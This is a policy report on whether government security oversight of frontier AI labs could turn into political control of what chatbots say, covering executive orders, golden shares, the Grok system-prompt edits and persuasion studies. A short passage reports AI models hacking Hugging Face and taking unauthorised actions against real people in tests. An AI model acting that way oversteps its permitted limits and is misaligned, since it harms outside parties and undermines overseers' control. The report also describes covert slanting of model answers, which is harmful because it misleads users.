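# Could Security Oversight of AI Labs Become Political Control of What Models Say?

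## What is security oversight of an AI lab, and what counts as political control?

Security oversight of an AI lab is government power to inspect, monitor or restrict a company that develops AI, on grounds of catastrophic risk or national security. This report covers the labs that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Models are the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

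Political control of model behaviour means that officials cause a model to favour, disfavour or avoid viewpoints or facts for political reasons. They may order this or press for it informally (what Americans call jawboning). They may also get it without asking, if a company guesses what would please them and adjusts its model in advance (anticipatory compliance).

One person can end up able to exercise both security oversight and political control. Suppose a government places a director on a lab's board to watch for bioweapons risks. The company now has a reason to please that director on every subject, including how its chatbot describes the government's record. Whether this changes what the chatbot says depends a good deal on what powers the director has and over which decisions.

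Governments have serious reasons to want such powers. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. A rival state might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained program, and run it without safeguards. Developers might also lose control of a system that acts on its own. The labs accept that these risks are real, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, covers all of them.

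The cyber risk stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute then counted 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during its tests, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The testers had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the count doesn't show how the models behave in everyday use. But such incidents explain why officials want to examine models before their public release.

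### The tools

Most of the tools for security oversight come from older dealings between governments and companies, many of them over foreign investment. When a foreign buyer wants part of a sensitive American business, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can approve the deal on conditions. A contract called a mitigation agreement records those conditions. It might require the company to keep data in the United States or to control who enters a building.

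The government might also put people inside the company. A security director is a board member whom the government appoints or approves to protect security interests, and who votes like any other director. A monitor checks and reports on compliance, often without the power to block decisions. The monitor may be a civil servant, an accounting firm, or a private evaluator working inside the lab.

A golden share is a special share, often of trivial value, that lets its holder veto named decisions or make appointments. The US government took one in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. An ordinary minority stake is weaker in one respect, since 5% of the votes cannot block much, but its holder can vote on whatever comes before the shareholders, whereas a golden share covers only the decisions named in its terms.

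The most developed model is the rules for defence contractors under foreign ownership. A contractor with a foreign parent must shut the parent out of its classified work, and the Pentagon offers several arrangements for this, some stricter than others. Under a special security agreement, the parent keeps some seats on the board, but government-approved American directors with security clearances outnumber its representatives and sit on a committee that guards classified information. Under a proxy agreement, the parent gives up nearly all its voting rights to American citizens with clearances, who run the business as if they owned it. The parent keeps the profits and a say over a few large matters, such as a sale of the company.

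Some people in AI policy would apply arrangements like these to American-owned labs, or copy the resident inspectors whom federal regulators station at nuclear plants. But directors under the contractor rules have one clear job, to keep a foreign owner away from secrets, and no role in what the firm tells the public. A domestic lab has no foreign owner to keep out, so the job would have to be redefined. The old limits would carry over if the new job were to "prevent theft of the weights", but not if it were to "protect national security".

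### What is in force in December 2026

Federal oversight of the labs rests mainly on an executive order, a set of testing agreements and a pledge, all of them voluntary for the companies.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The 30 days end at that release to partners, not at public release as press accounts often suggest. Under section 3(c), the review provisions do not authorise any compulsory licensing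 or preclearance.

The most reassuring feature of the order, as far as political control is concerned, is that its test covers only a model's cyber capability, not its opinions. A standard clause near the end is less reassuring, because under it the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A lab that thought officials were stretching the review would have to sue under some other law.

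The working framework that followed is harder to judge because the administration briefed companies on it on 4 August but kept the document private. According to Nolan's sources and other press reports, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though nobody has clearly defined either phrase. Officials reportedly told companies to submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office was still refusing to produce key documents in the autumn, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the review keeps to the order's subject.

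A small unit of the Commerce Department does separate testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and as of late 2026 is called CAISSI because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

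Developers often give the unit versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. This testing gives officials a close view of dangerous capabilities but little influence over what ordinary users read. The unit is also tiny, with a budget of $10 million a year, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

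The pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, and the people in these roles answer to the company.

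None of these arrangements gives the government a director, a share or a formal veto inside a lab, but "voluntary" may understate the pressure on labs to comply. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reasonably infers that a developer may release a model over officials' objections but knows that legal and financial retaliation could follow. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". That probably overstates what the order does, but a company's lawyers could plausibly see their position that way after June.

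### What is only proposed

OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the order. Under the blueprint, Congress would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

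Khan (2026), in a provision-by-provision commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that such a gate is binding only to the extent that CAISI can keep up. She contrasted it with the plan Anthropic published eight days later, which borrows from aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

Khan has a point about whether the scheme would work as safety regulation, but the same feature makes political control harder, because an evaluator who cannot halt a release has much less leverage over the company, on any topic, than one who can. The blueprint's vagueness, however, makes political control easier. Khan noted that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", the term on which the evaluations, the whistleblower protections and the liability rules all depend. An undefined danger is easier to stretch to cover other concerns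 than a classified test of hacking skill.

The government could also gain influence over a lab by owning part of it. In mid-2026 OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the federal government 5% of the company, and hoped other labs would do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. OpenAI presented the stake as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. Axios pointed out that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit an OpenAI release. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, predicted in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* that government board members would consider using AI companies to advance other political aims. The institute based this prediction on incentives and offered no case of it happening.

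A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would hold the voting shares and use them to "block decisions that hurt the American people", as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders put it in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. In an earlier opinion piece, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had promised the government equal representation on each company's board. The announcement of the bill mentions voting shares but not board seats.

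Before the November midterm elections, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. Whatever the result, if the bill has not passed when the new Congress sits in January, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

The Sanders plan is only partly security oversight. Its grounds also include jobs, privacy and mental health, and half the votes in a company could be used to influence how its chatbot talks as easily as how it protects its model weights. The plan has some protection against political control, because the president would have to nominate commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. But nothing in the announcement bars the commission from making decisions about content.

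### Where a model's behaviour is set

An official who wanted to change what a model tells the public could try to influence it at several points. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, and their choice of text affects which facts and phrasings it learns. They then fine-tune it by rewarding some answers over others, often guided by a model specification, a document that describes how the company wants the model to behave (Anthropic calls its own a constitution). In the finished product, each conversation starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. Output filters, which are separate programs, can block an answer before it reaches the user. The company also decides which version to release, when, and to whom. Retraining a large model can take months, but an engineer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. A user who notices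 a changed answer can rarely tell which of all these methods caused it. Pre-release review directly affects the release decision, and it affects the rest only if the company changes something to secure its launch date.

### Viewpoint rules and safety rules

Officials who review a model will sometimes ask for changes, and many of those requests will be proper. Whether a request is proper depends on the kind of rule officials want. A safety rule restricts dangerous help regardless of the opinion a user expresses, while a viewpoint rule depends on that opinion. A rough test is to change only the political opinion in a user's request and see whether the rule still gives the same result.

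An official who requires a model to refuse requests for a step-by-step protocol to make a pathogen spread more easily is doing security oversight. The model would refuse supporters and opponents of the government alike, and it could still argue either side of whether such research should be legal. The rule will inconvenience some honest biologists, which is a real drawback but not a political one.

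Suppose an official tells a lab that its model must describe a current war as defensive and leave out reports of civilian deaths. An answer that used the same sources but called the war aggressive would break the rule, though neither answer would give anyone a new means of doing harm. This is a viewpoint rule even if the official believes that criticism of the war helps the enemy. A ban on revealing current troop locations would be a safety rule, because it applies equally to the war's critics and supporters.

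Rules against election misinformation can be hard to classify as either security oversight or political control. A rule against giving out false polling dates passes the test easily, because anyone can check the date and a false one can stop supporters of either party from voting. A rule against saying that an election was stolen is much harder to classify. Courts or recounts have settled some specific claims of that kind, but others mix fact with judgement about whether the voting rules were fair, and the officials who decide what counts as misinformation may owe their jobs to the election in question. Neutral wording does not solve this, because officials can choose to enforce a neutral rule only against errors that hurt their own side. Classifying such a rule therefore requires knowing who decides what is false and whether they have ever ruled against their political allies.

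Whether control is political also depends on who caused the model's behaviour and why, which the type of rule doesn't show. A lab that slants its own model with no official involved may deserve criticism, but that is not political control in the sense used here. Officials, meanwhile, can use a safety power to get the viewpoint they want without writing any rule about viewpoints. They could let a cyber review drag on, record only safety reasons for the delay, and leave the company to work out that they really objected to its chatbot's answers about the war.

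## Why might security oversight spread to what a model says?

For security oversight to turn into political control, four things must happen in turn: an overseer gains leverage over a company, an official wants a change in what the model tells the public, the company makes the change, and nobody detects or reverses it. If any one of these fails, the public gets much the same answers as before. Doubters can therefore argue that one step is unlikely without having to show that officials are virtuous.

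### Leverage

A lab that has finished a model wants to sell it before a rival releases one, so anyone who can delay the release has leverage, even without a formal veto. In *Locked Down*, Leicht recounts how the Trump administration came to accept the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Over several rounds of negotiation, Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The talks concerned a safety rule, and officials had good reason to hold them, but they were already bargaining over what a model refuses while the company waited for their agreement.

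Doubters reply that the government has this leverage anyway. In June 2026, an export-control letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down two models for everyone, though no official sat on the company's board. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days and that, by Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with defined emergency remedies and safeguards against capture. He thinks such an agency would be less open to politics than the present mix of emergency orders and closed-door pressure.

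That argument works if the agency replaces the blunt tools. If officials keep those tools and also gain a post inside the lab, they have more leverage. They could also use the post less visibly. An Anthropic customer sued over the June letter within two weeks, but a director's remark before a board meeting is hard to sue over.

### A request about content

Some security categories can be stretched to cover political speech, although most people who test models for hacking skill have no reason to care how a chatbot describes the president. An influence operation, for example, is a covert campaign to sway public opinion, often run by a foreign state. A reviewer can reasonably check whether a model will write thousands of posts under false identities. But if the foreign campaign claims a war is going badly, and many citizens think so too, a reviewer who asks the lab to keep "adversary narratives"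 out of its model's answers is objecting to the claim itself rather than to the false identities. Oversight of "radicalisation" can expand in the same way, from having a model refuse to recruit for a violent group to having it steer users away from a lawful movement that the government dislikes.

The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, thinks security oversight has begun to spread to what models say. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), its staff argue that the people who define "safe" and "aligned" AI will gain influence over what the tools say. They compare proposals to embed outside safety evaluators in labs with the early growth of content moderation on social media, when supposedly neutral experts inserted themselves as overseers.

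The foundation's evidence is mostly about careers and funding. An adviser to OpenAI's 2023 programme on public input into AI rules had earlier proposed ways to slow or limit Donald Trump's Facebook posts as alternatives to a ban. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for the labs, works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. These facts are relevant to who might hold oversight jobs, but the foundation gives no case of an evaluator asking a lab to change a political answer. METR is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own, which doesn't involve judging a model's opinions.

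The June executive order covers only cyber capability, which supports those who doubt that security oversight will spread to what a model says. This limit supports their view less if the request comes from a political appointee who holds no security post but has influence over the person who does.

### Compliance

A lab might agree to an official's request because refusing could delay a launch, lose it a federal contract or bring on an investigation, while agreeing might only mean adding two sentences to a system prompt. Executives could tell themselves that the change is trivial and that the goodwill will protect things they care about more, including real safety work. Social media companies faced a similar choice when officials pressured them over users' posts.

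Anticipatory compliance doesn't require a request. Staff preparing a model for review might soften its answers about the government because they want the meeting to go well. The engineer who makes the edit could sincerely describe it as an improvement in tone, and an investigator would later find no order to make it.

Several things could limit this spread. Employees leak, users can switch to a rival, and a lab might have a free-speech defence for its model specification. Labs also stand up to officials. Anthropic sought limits on how its models would be used, and in March 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. That episode can support either side of the argument, because it shows that one lab was willing to resist, but what followed could deter others.

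### Detection and reversal

A user would struggle to notice a political slant in a model's answer, because they see one answer in a private conversation and have nothing to compare it with. A slanted answer also need not contain anything false. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes "covert political bias", in which a model adds caveats to one side's claims or scrutinises one side's ideas harder. In the paper's tests, a leading model's answers to matched requests about left-wing and right-wing topics differed markedly in engagement, emphasis and tone.

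Even an audit can miss a change if it looks only at averages. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users with randomly assigned political identities hold 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Timoneda also compared two releases of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, on abortion, scoring answers from 0 (most opposed to legal abortion) to 10. When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users in February, its answers averaged 9.2. By July, Grok 4.3 gave these users answers between 3.9 and 4.7, while it still agreed with conservatives. Yet the overall average, with refusals counted as neutral, fell only from 5.10 to 4.72.

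Timoneda could not tell from outside whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training. Nothing suggests that an official was involved. The comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved conversations with the older release, which nobody can query anymore.

Doubters can reasonably point to automated monitoring. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that needs no access to a model's internals. An auditor asks a model the same general questions at two times, converts the answers into numerical vectors, and checks whether the two batches differ more than they would if the answers were randomly shuffled between them. In trials with religious and political edits to system prompts, the test was right 95% to 100% of the time, even when the prompt told the model not to state its beliefs openly.

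The test's sensitivity is also a weakness, because a typing error in a system prompt can set it off. A lab that updates its product every week would trigger it constantly, and someone would have to work out which changes were political. Kröger and Barkett did not try the test on fine-tuning or altered training data, which an outsider may find harder to isolate. So the test could catch a crude edit to a stable product, but it would not show who wanted it or why.

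### The Grok edits of 2025

The best-documented example of a single edit changing a chatbot's answers comes from xAI. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, according to the company statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). For several hours, Grok spread false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed.

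xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had got around the company's review process, but did not name the person. It promised tighter checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication of its system prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll drew criticism in the same period, and xAI did not clarify whether the May edit had caused them, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

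xAI kept adjusting Grok by changing its prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several rewrites of the "Ask Grok" prompt within one week in July 2025. On 12 July, xAI added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

No known evidence connects these edits to a government, so they are not cases of political control. They do show that such control would take little technical work, since one change to one file affected answers on unrelated subjects across the whole service. Users spotted the May edit within hours, which supports the doubters' view that such edits would be detected. But that edit was very clumsy. An instruction to mention civilian deaths only when asked would have drawn much less attention, and nobody knows how many edits went unnoticed. xAI never published the altered May prompt,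 as Kröger and Barkett point out, so outsiders could not study even this widely known edit.

### What the chain adds up to

Some invented numbers help to show how the links combine. Nobody has measured any of these chances, and they serve only as an illustration.

Suppose that in a given year an overseer has a 0.5 chance of gaining usable leverage. If so, there is a 0.6 chance that an official wants a political change, then a 0.4 chance that the company complies, and then a 0.5 chance that nobody detects or reverses it. The chance of all four in one year is

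0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

Over eight years, the length of two presidential terms, the chance of at least one such episode is 1 − 0.94⁸, or about 39%.

The inside post accounts for only part of that, because a government without one still has contracts, export controls and investigations. If its chance of gaining leverage is half as large, at 0.25, and everything else stays the same, the yearly figure falls to 3% and the eight-year figure to about 22%. The inside post therefore adds 3 percentage points a year, or about 17 over eight years.

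The eight-year figures assume that each year's risk is independent, which is unrealistic. An administration that wants political control this year will probably want it next year, and one that doesn't probably won't. Suppose half of all governments would produce a 12% yearly risk and the other half none. The average is still 6%, but the chance of at least one episode over eight years drops to about 32%, almost entirely because repeated episodes are now concentrated under the same governments.

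The multiplication also leaves out anticipatory compliance, in which a lab acts without waiting for an official's request, so the true risk is higher. An inside post could also affect detection as well as leverage. A monitor bound to secrecy might make a change harder to detect, while one who had to publish every request might make it easier. In the invented example, halving the chance that a change goes undetected, from 0.5 to 0.25, would cancel all the risk the post adds.

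### How far a slanted model could move opinion

None of this would matter much if chatbots could not change anyone's mind. They can, at least in experiments where researchers tell them to.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which typically lasted nine minutes. The leading models of early 2025 shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up on one of those models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

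Fine-tuning affected persuasiveness more than a model's size did. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Someone who wanted a more persuasive model would therefore not need a bigger one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

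Later models were persuasive compared with ordinary campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in all. In the first, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. In the second, four models from late 2025 argued against participants' existing views and shifted between 12% and 19% of those views on average.

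The comparison with advertising is not entirely fair, because the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chat ran to seven turns. Chen and colleagues also tested only two issues and measured opinion immediately afterwards. They counted people who switched sides, whereas the British study measured how far opinions moved along a scale, so the results can't be compared directly.

People may not act on the opinions they give in a survey, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive chat with a chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.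 Much of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute worked on both Hackenburg studies. Measuring this risk is a proper job for a security body, but it makes political persuasion one of that body's interests, and the work needs watching so that studying the risk does not become managing opinion.

In all these experiments, researchers told the chatbot to argue a case and paid people to listen. A lab that quietly gave in to an official would be more likely to change what its chatbot emphasizes than to make it argue a case. The closest test of this is an older, smaller study, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that was either neutral or had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. Participants asked it about obscure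 political topics, then divided a city budget after hearing its advice.

Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. But on topics that liberals tend to favour, the liberal version persuaded people no more than the neutral one did. The researchers used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the direction of these results matters more than their exact size.

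Exposing a model's bias may still reduce its influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk 2,144 participants out of misconceptions. Among people who received no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell significantly less among those who had read that the chatbot was politically biased. This seems to conflict with the finding of Fisher and colleagues, but noticing bias during a conversation is different from being told about it beforehand. If it takes an explicit warning to reduce the influence, a government that captured a model would lose much of its influence once the public found out, and so would have a strong reason to keep the capture secret.

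### Officials or companies?

People who accept most of this evidence still disagree about whom to fear. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, fears the state. In June 2026 he warned conservatives against a "central government AI" that could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and "curate reality" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He expected this to be much worse than the limits on social media during the COVID pandemic. Sacks was attacking government ownership, so his warning applies less directly to a monitor who can inspect a lab but has no vote in its decisions.

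In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that the history of government control over communications technology shows dangers to speech as well as to competition, and he prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules. The administration already holds equity stakes in about 20 private companies, according to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI* (2026).

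In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Cato analyst Juan Londono (2026) called a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways. But a week later, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argued that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk. He also wrote in the Washington Examiner that if the administration gives up its light-touch approach now, it will probably impose harsher rules when more powerful models arrive.

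The lawyer Preston Byrne treats the most sweeping safety proposals as censorship from the start. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026) accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, of wanting draconian government control over speech and publication. The Yudkowsky post he quoted asked only for surviving AI to become a bipartisan cause. A halt to development would restrict what companies could publish, but the restriction would apply whatever opinions their models expressed.

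Sanders sees the danger in a few companies making decisions that affect everyone while the public has no vote on them. He says the government's shares would let it block harmful decisions and push for policies that help Americans. This is a real argument about accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But the government of the day would decide what counts as harm, and the people in it might see a model's answer as harmful because it makes them look bad.

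Timoneda's concern about companies is narrower and better supported. Whoever controls a chatbot's political behaviour can change it without notice, and no outside body checks its political content. The Grok edits support this concern. They did not require a government official, so removing security oversight would not solve the problem.

Timoneda found that different companies' models handled abortion differently. OpenAI's GPT usually took a position and leaned towards the user's own, Google's Gemma refused every time, and Grok went along only with conservatives. Because each company can slant only its own model, a user who distrusts one can try another. But a government that supervises all the leading American labs could press them all in the same direction.

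## Have government shares and directors stayed within their security purpose?

Governments have held special shares, approved directors and stationed inspectors at steelmakers, aircraft and weapons manufacturers, reactor operators and lenders. Few of these companies publish anything, so their history can show whether security powers spread even when speech is not at issue. Some of these powers have spread well beyond security, while others have stayed within their original purpose for decades.

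### The US Steel golden share

In June 2025 Trump let Nippon Steel buy US Steel, a purchase that President Biden had blocked on security grounds five months earlier. The companies had to sign a national security agreement and issue the government a single golden share, which pays no dividend but lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions. According to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), the veto covers moving the headquarters, production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment, buying American competitors, and some decisions on plant closures, labour, trade and foreign sourcing.

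A country at war needs steel, so some of these terms plausibly serve defence, but others are harder to explain that way. The agreement stops the company from selling steel on the spot market at far below the going price, according to S&P Global (2025). Another clause, in the company's charter, protects the company from a hostile investor more than it protects the country. It names people who may never exercise the president's vetoes for him, including executives of Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace US Steel's chief executive.

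The charter also names Trump personally. According to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025), the listed decisions need written consent from him or someone he designates while he is president, but under any other president the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House insisted that the share belonged to whoever was president. Trump told reporters that it "gives you total control", according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). Stephen Heifetz, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments, told S&P Global that the president's direct role was unique but might change little, since the agencies answer to the president anyway. But a president can act on a whim, whereas an agency usually has to get several officials to agree and keep a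 record of the decision.

The first test of the golden share came within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, where it had idled the two blast furnaces in 2019 and 2023. It promised to keep paying the plant's roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then phoned the chief executive to say he would not allow the stoppage and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Paoli (2025), *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The company dropped the plan within days. The White House confirmed that it had blocked the decision by threatening to use the share (Associated Press, *The White House says it blocked US Steel's decision*, 2025). Because the threat worked, Trump did not have to issue a formal veto or give reasons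 for one.

Granite City makes sheet steel for construction, containers, pipes and cars, and the public argument was about the plant and its workers rather than any weapon that needed its steel. But officials may not have exceeded their written powers, which covered plant closures. The agreement also protected Granite City until June 2027, with an exception for temporary idling, and US Steel said it had complied throughout. Negotiators had already gone beyond defence to protecting jobs when they put factory closures into a document about national security. Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) treats the continued operation of the company's American plants as a matter of national security in itself, and on that view almost any closure is a security question.

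It is less clear whether the intervention hurt the company. The R Street Institute calls the plant unprofitable, but US Steel restarted one of the plant's furnaces in March and hired about 400 people, citing customer demand (US Steel, 2026).

Trump's November 2025 letter also filled the board seat, which the companies had described as one for an independent director. He appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. The letter said Shapiro would serve as long as he worked for the government, unless Trump decided otherwise, so he is not independent of the president, though he is independent of Nippon Steel.

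The share has since affected wage talks without anyone using it. In Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), the law professor Alvin Velazquez says the veto on moving jobs abroad gives the steelworkers' union protection it would normally have to bargain for. He also calls the share a "wild card" under a president who is not committed to unions. The company and the union now have to guess what the president would want, much as a lab might when it prepares a model for review.

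### Intel and the other federal stakes

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, agreed in August 2025, involves much more money but gives it much less formal power. For $8.9 billion, the government took 9.9% of the company, with no board seat or right to inside information, and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Lutnick said the government did not intend to meddle in the business, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). So far, nothing public shows officials using the shares to direct what Intel does.

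The government paid for its Intel shares with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, most of them under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The Trump administration had put unpaid CHIPS Act money on hold by March 2025, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). In early August 2025, Trump publicly called on Intel's chief executive to resign.

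*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes what came next, using court documents that WIRED first reported. A Commerce lawyer, also named David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the mistake of thinking this was a negotiation. According to Intel's summary for its directors, he accepted that the board could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to consider how useful the administration's goodwill could be, for instance in its dealings with customers. The directors found the proposed terms unattractive, according to the minutes, but approved the deal two days later.

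The documents come from a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder. Intel's lawyers reject the shareholder's account, saying the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows the arrangement. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

If Intel's notes are accurate, officials had leverage over the company before the government owned any shares. The pressure came from withheld money and a threat to the chief executive's job, which strict limits on the government's voting could not restrain. This supports the argument that a government can pressure an AI lab without holding a post inside it. The voting limits also don't bind other companies. OPB reported that some analysts wondered whether firms hoping to please Trump would order more Intel chips.

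By July 2026 the administration had made about 30 equity or similar deals, worth roughly $26.7 billion, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). At least four agencies hold the stakes, but only one has clear legal authority to own shares, and there is no consolidated public record. Congress required more oversight of the 2008 bank rescue fund, creating a special inspector general who reported every quarter, a congressional oversight panel and standing audits. In *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026), Laura Taylor-Kale, a former assistant secretary of defence, welcomed the Intel suit because she thinks Congress has failed to push back.

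Under some deals the government votes with management, and under others it can vote as it likes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*. Nobody can say how often officials have pressured these companies. The public knows the details of Granite City partly because the White House was happy to take credit for saving a plant, whereas an official who had pressed a company for something embarrassing would have kept quiet.

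A federal stake in an AI lab could follow either model. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that the White House had released no details by July 2026. According to the same briefing, the Sanders bill would give the government board representation as well as votes, making its stake far more powerful than the one in Intel.

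### State shareholders in Europe

European governments have used ordinary shares for political ends too. In 2015 the board of the French carmaker Renault wanted shareholders to keep one vote per share by opting out of a recent French law that gave double votes to long-term shareholders, including the state. France's economy minister spent about $1.3 billion to raise the state's holding from 15% to almost 20% and defeated the opt-out, according to R Street. The think tank says the government wanted to protect its influence over jobs and Renault's partnership with Nissan.

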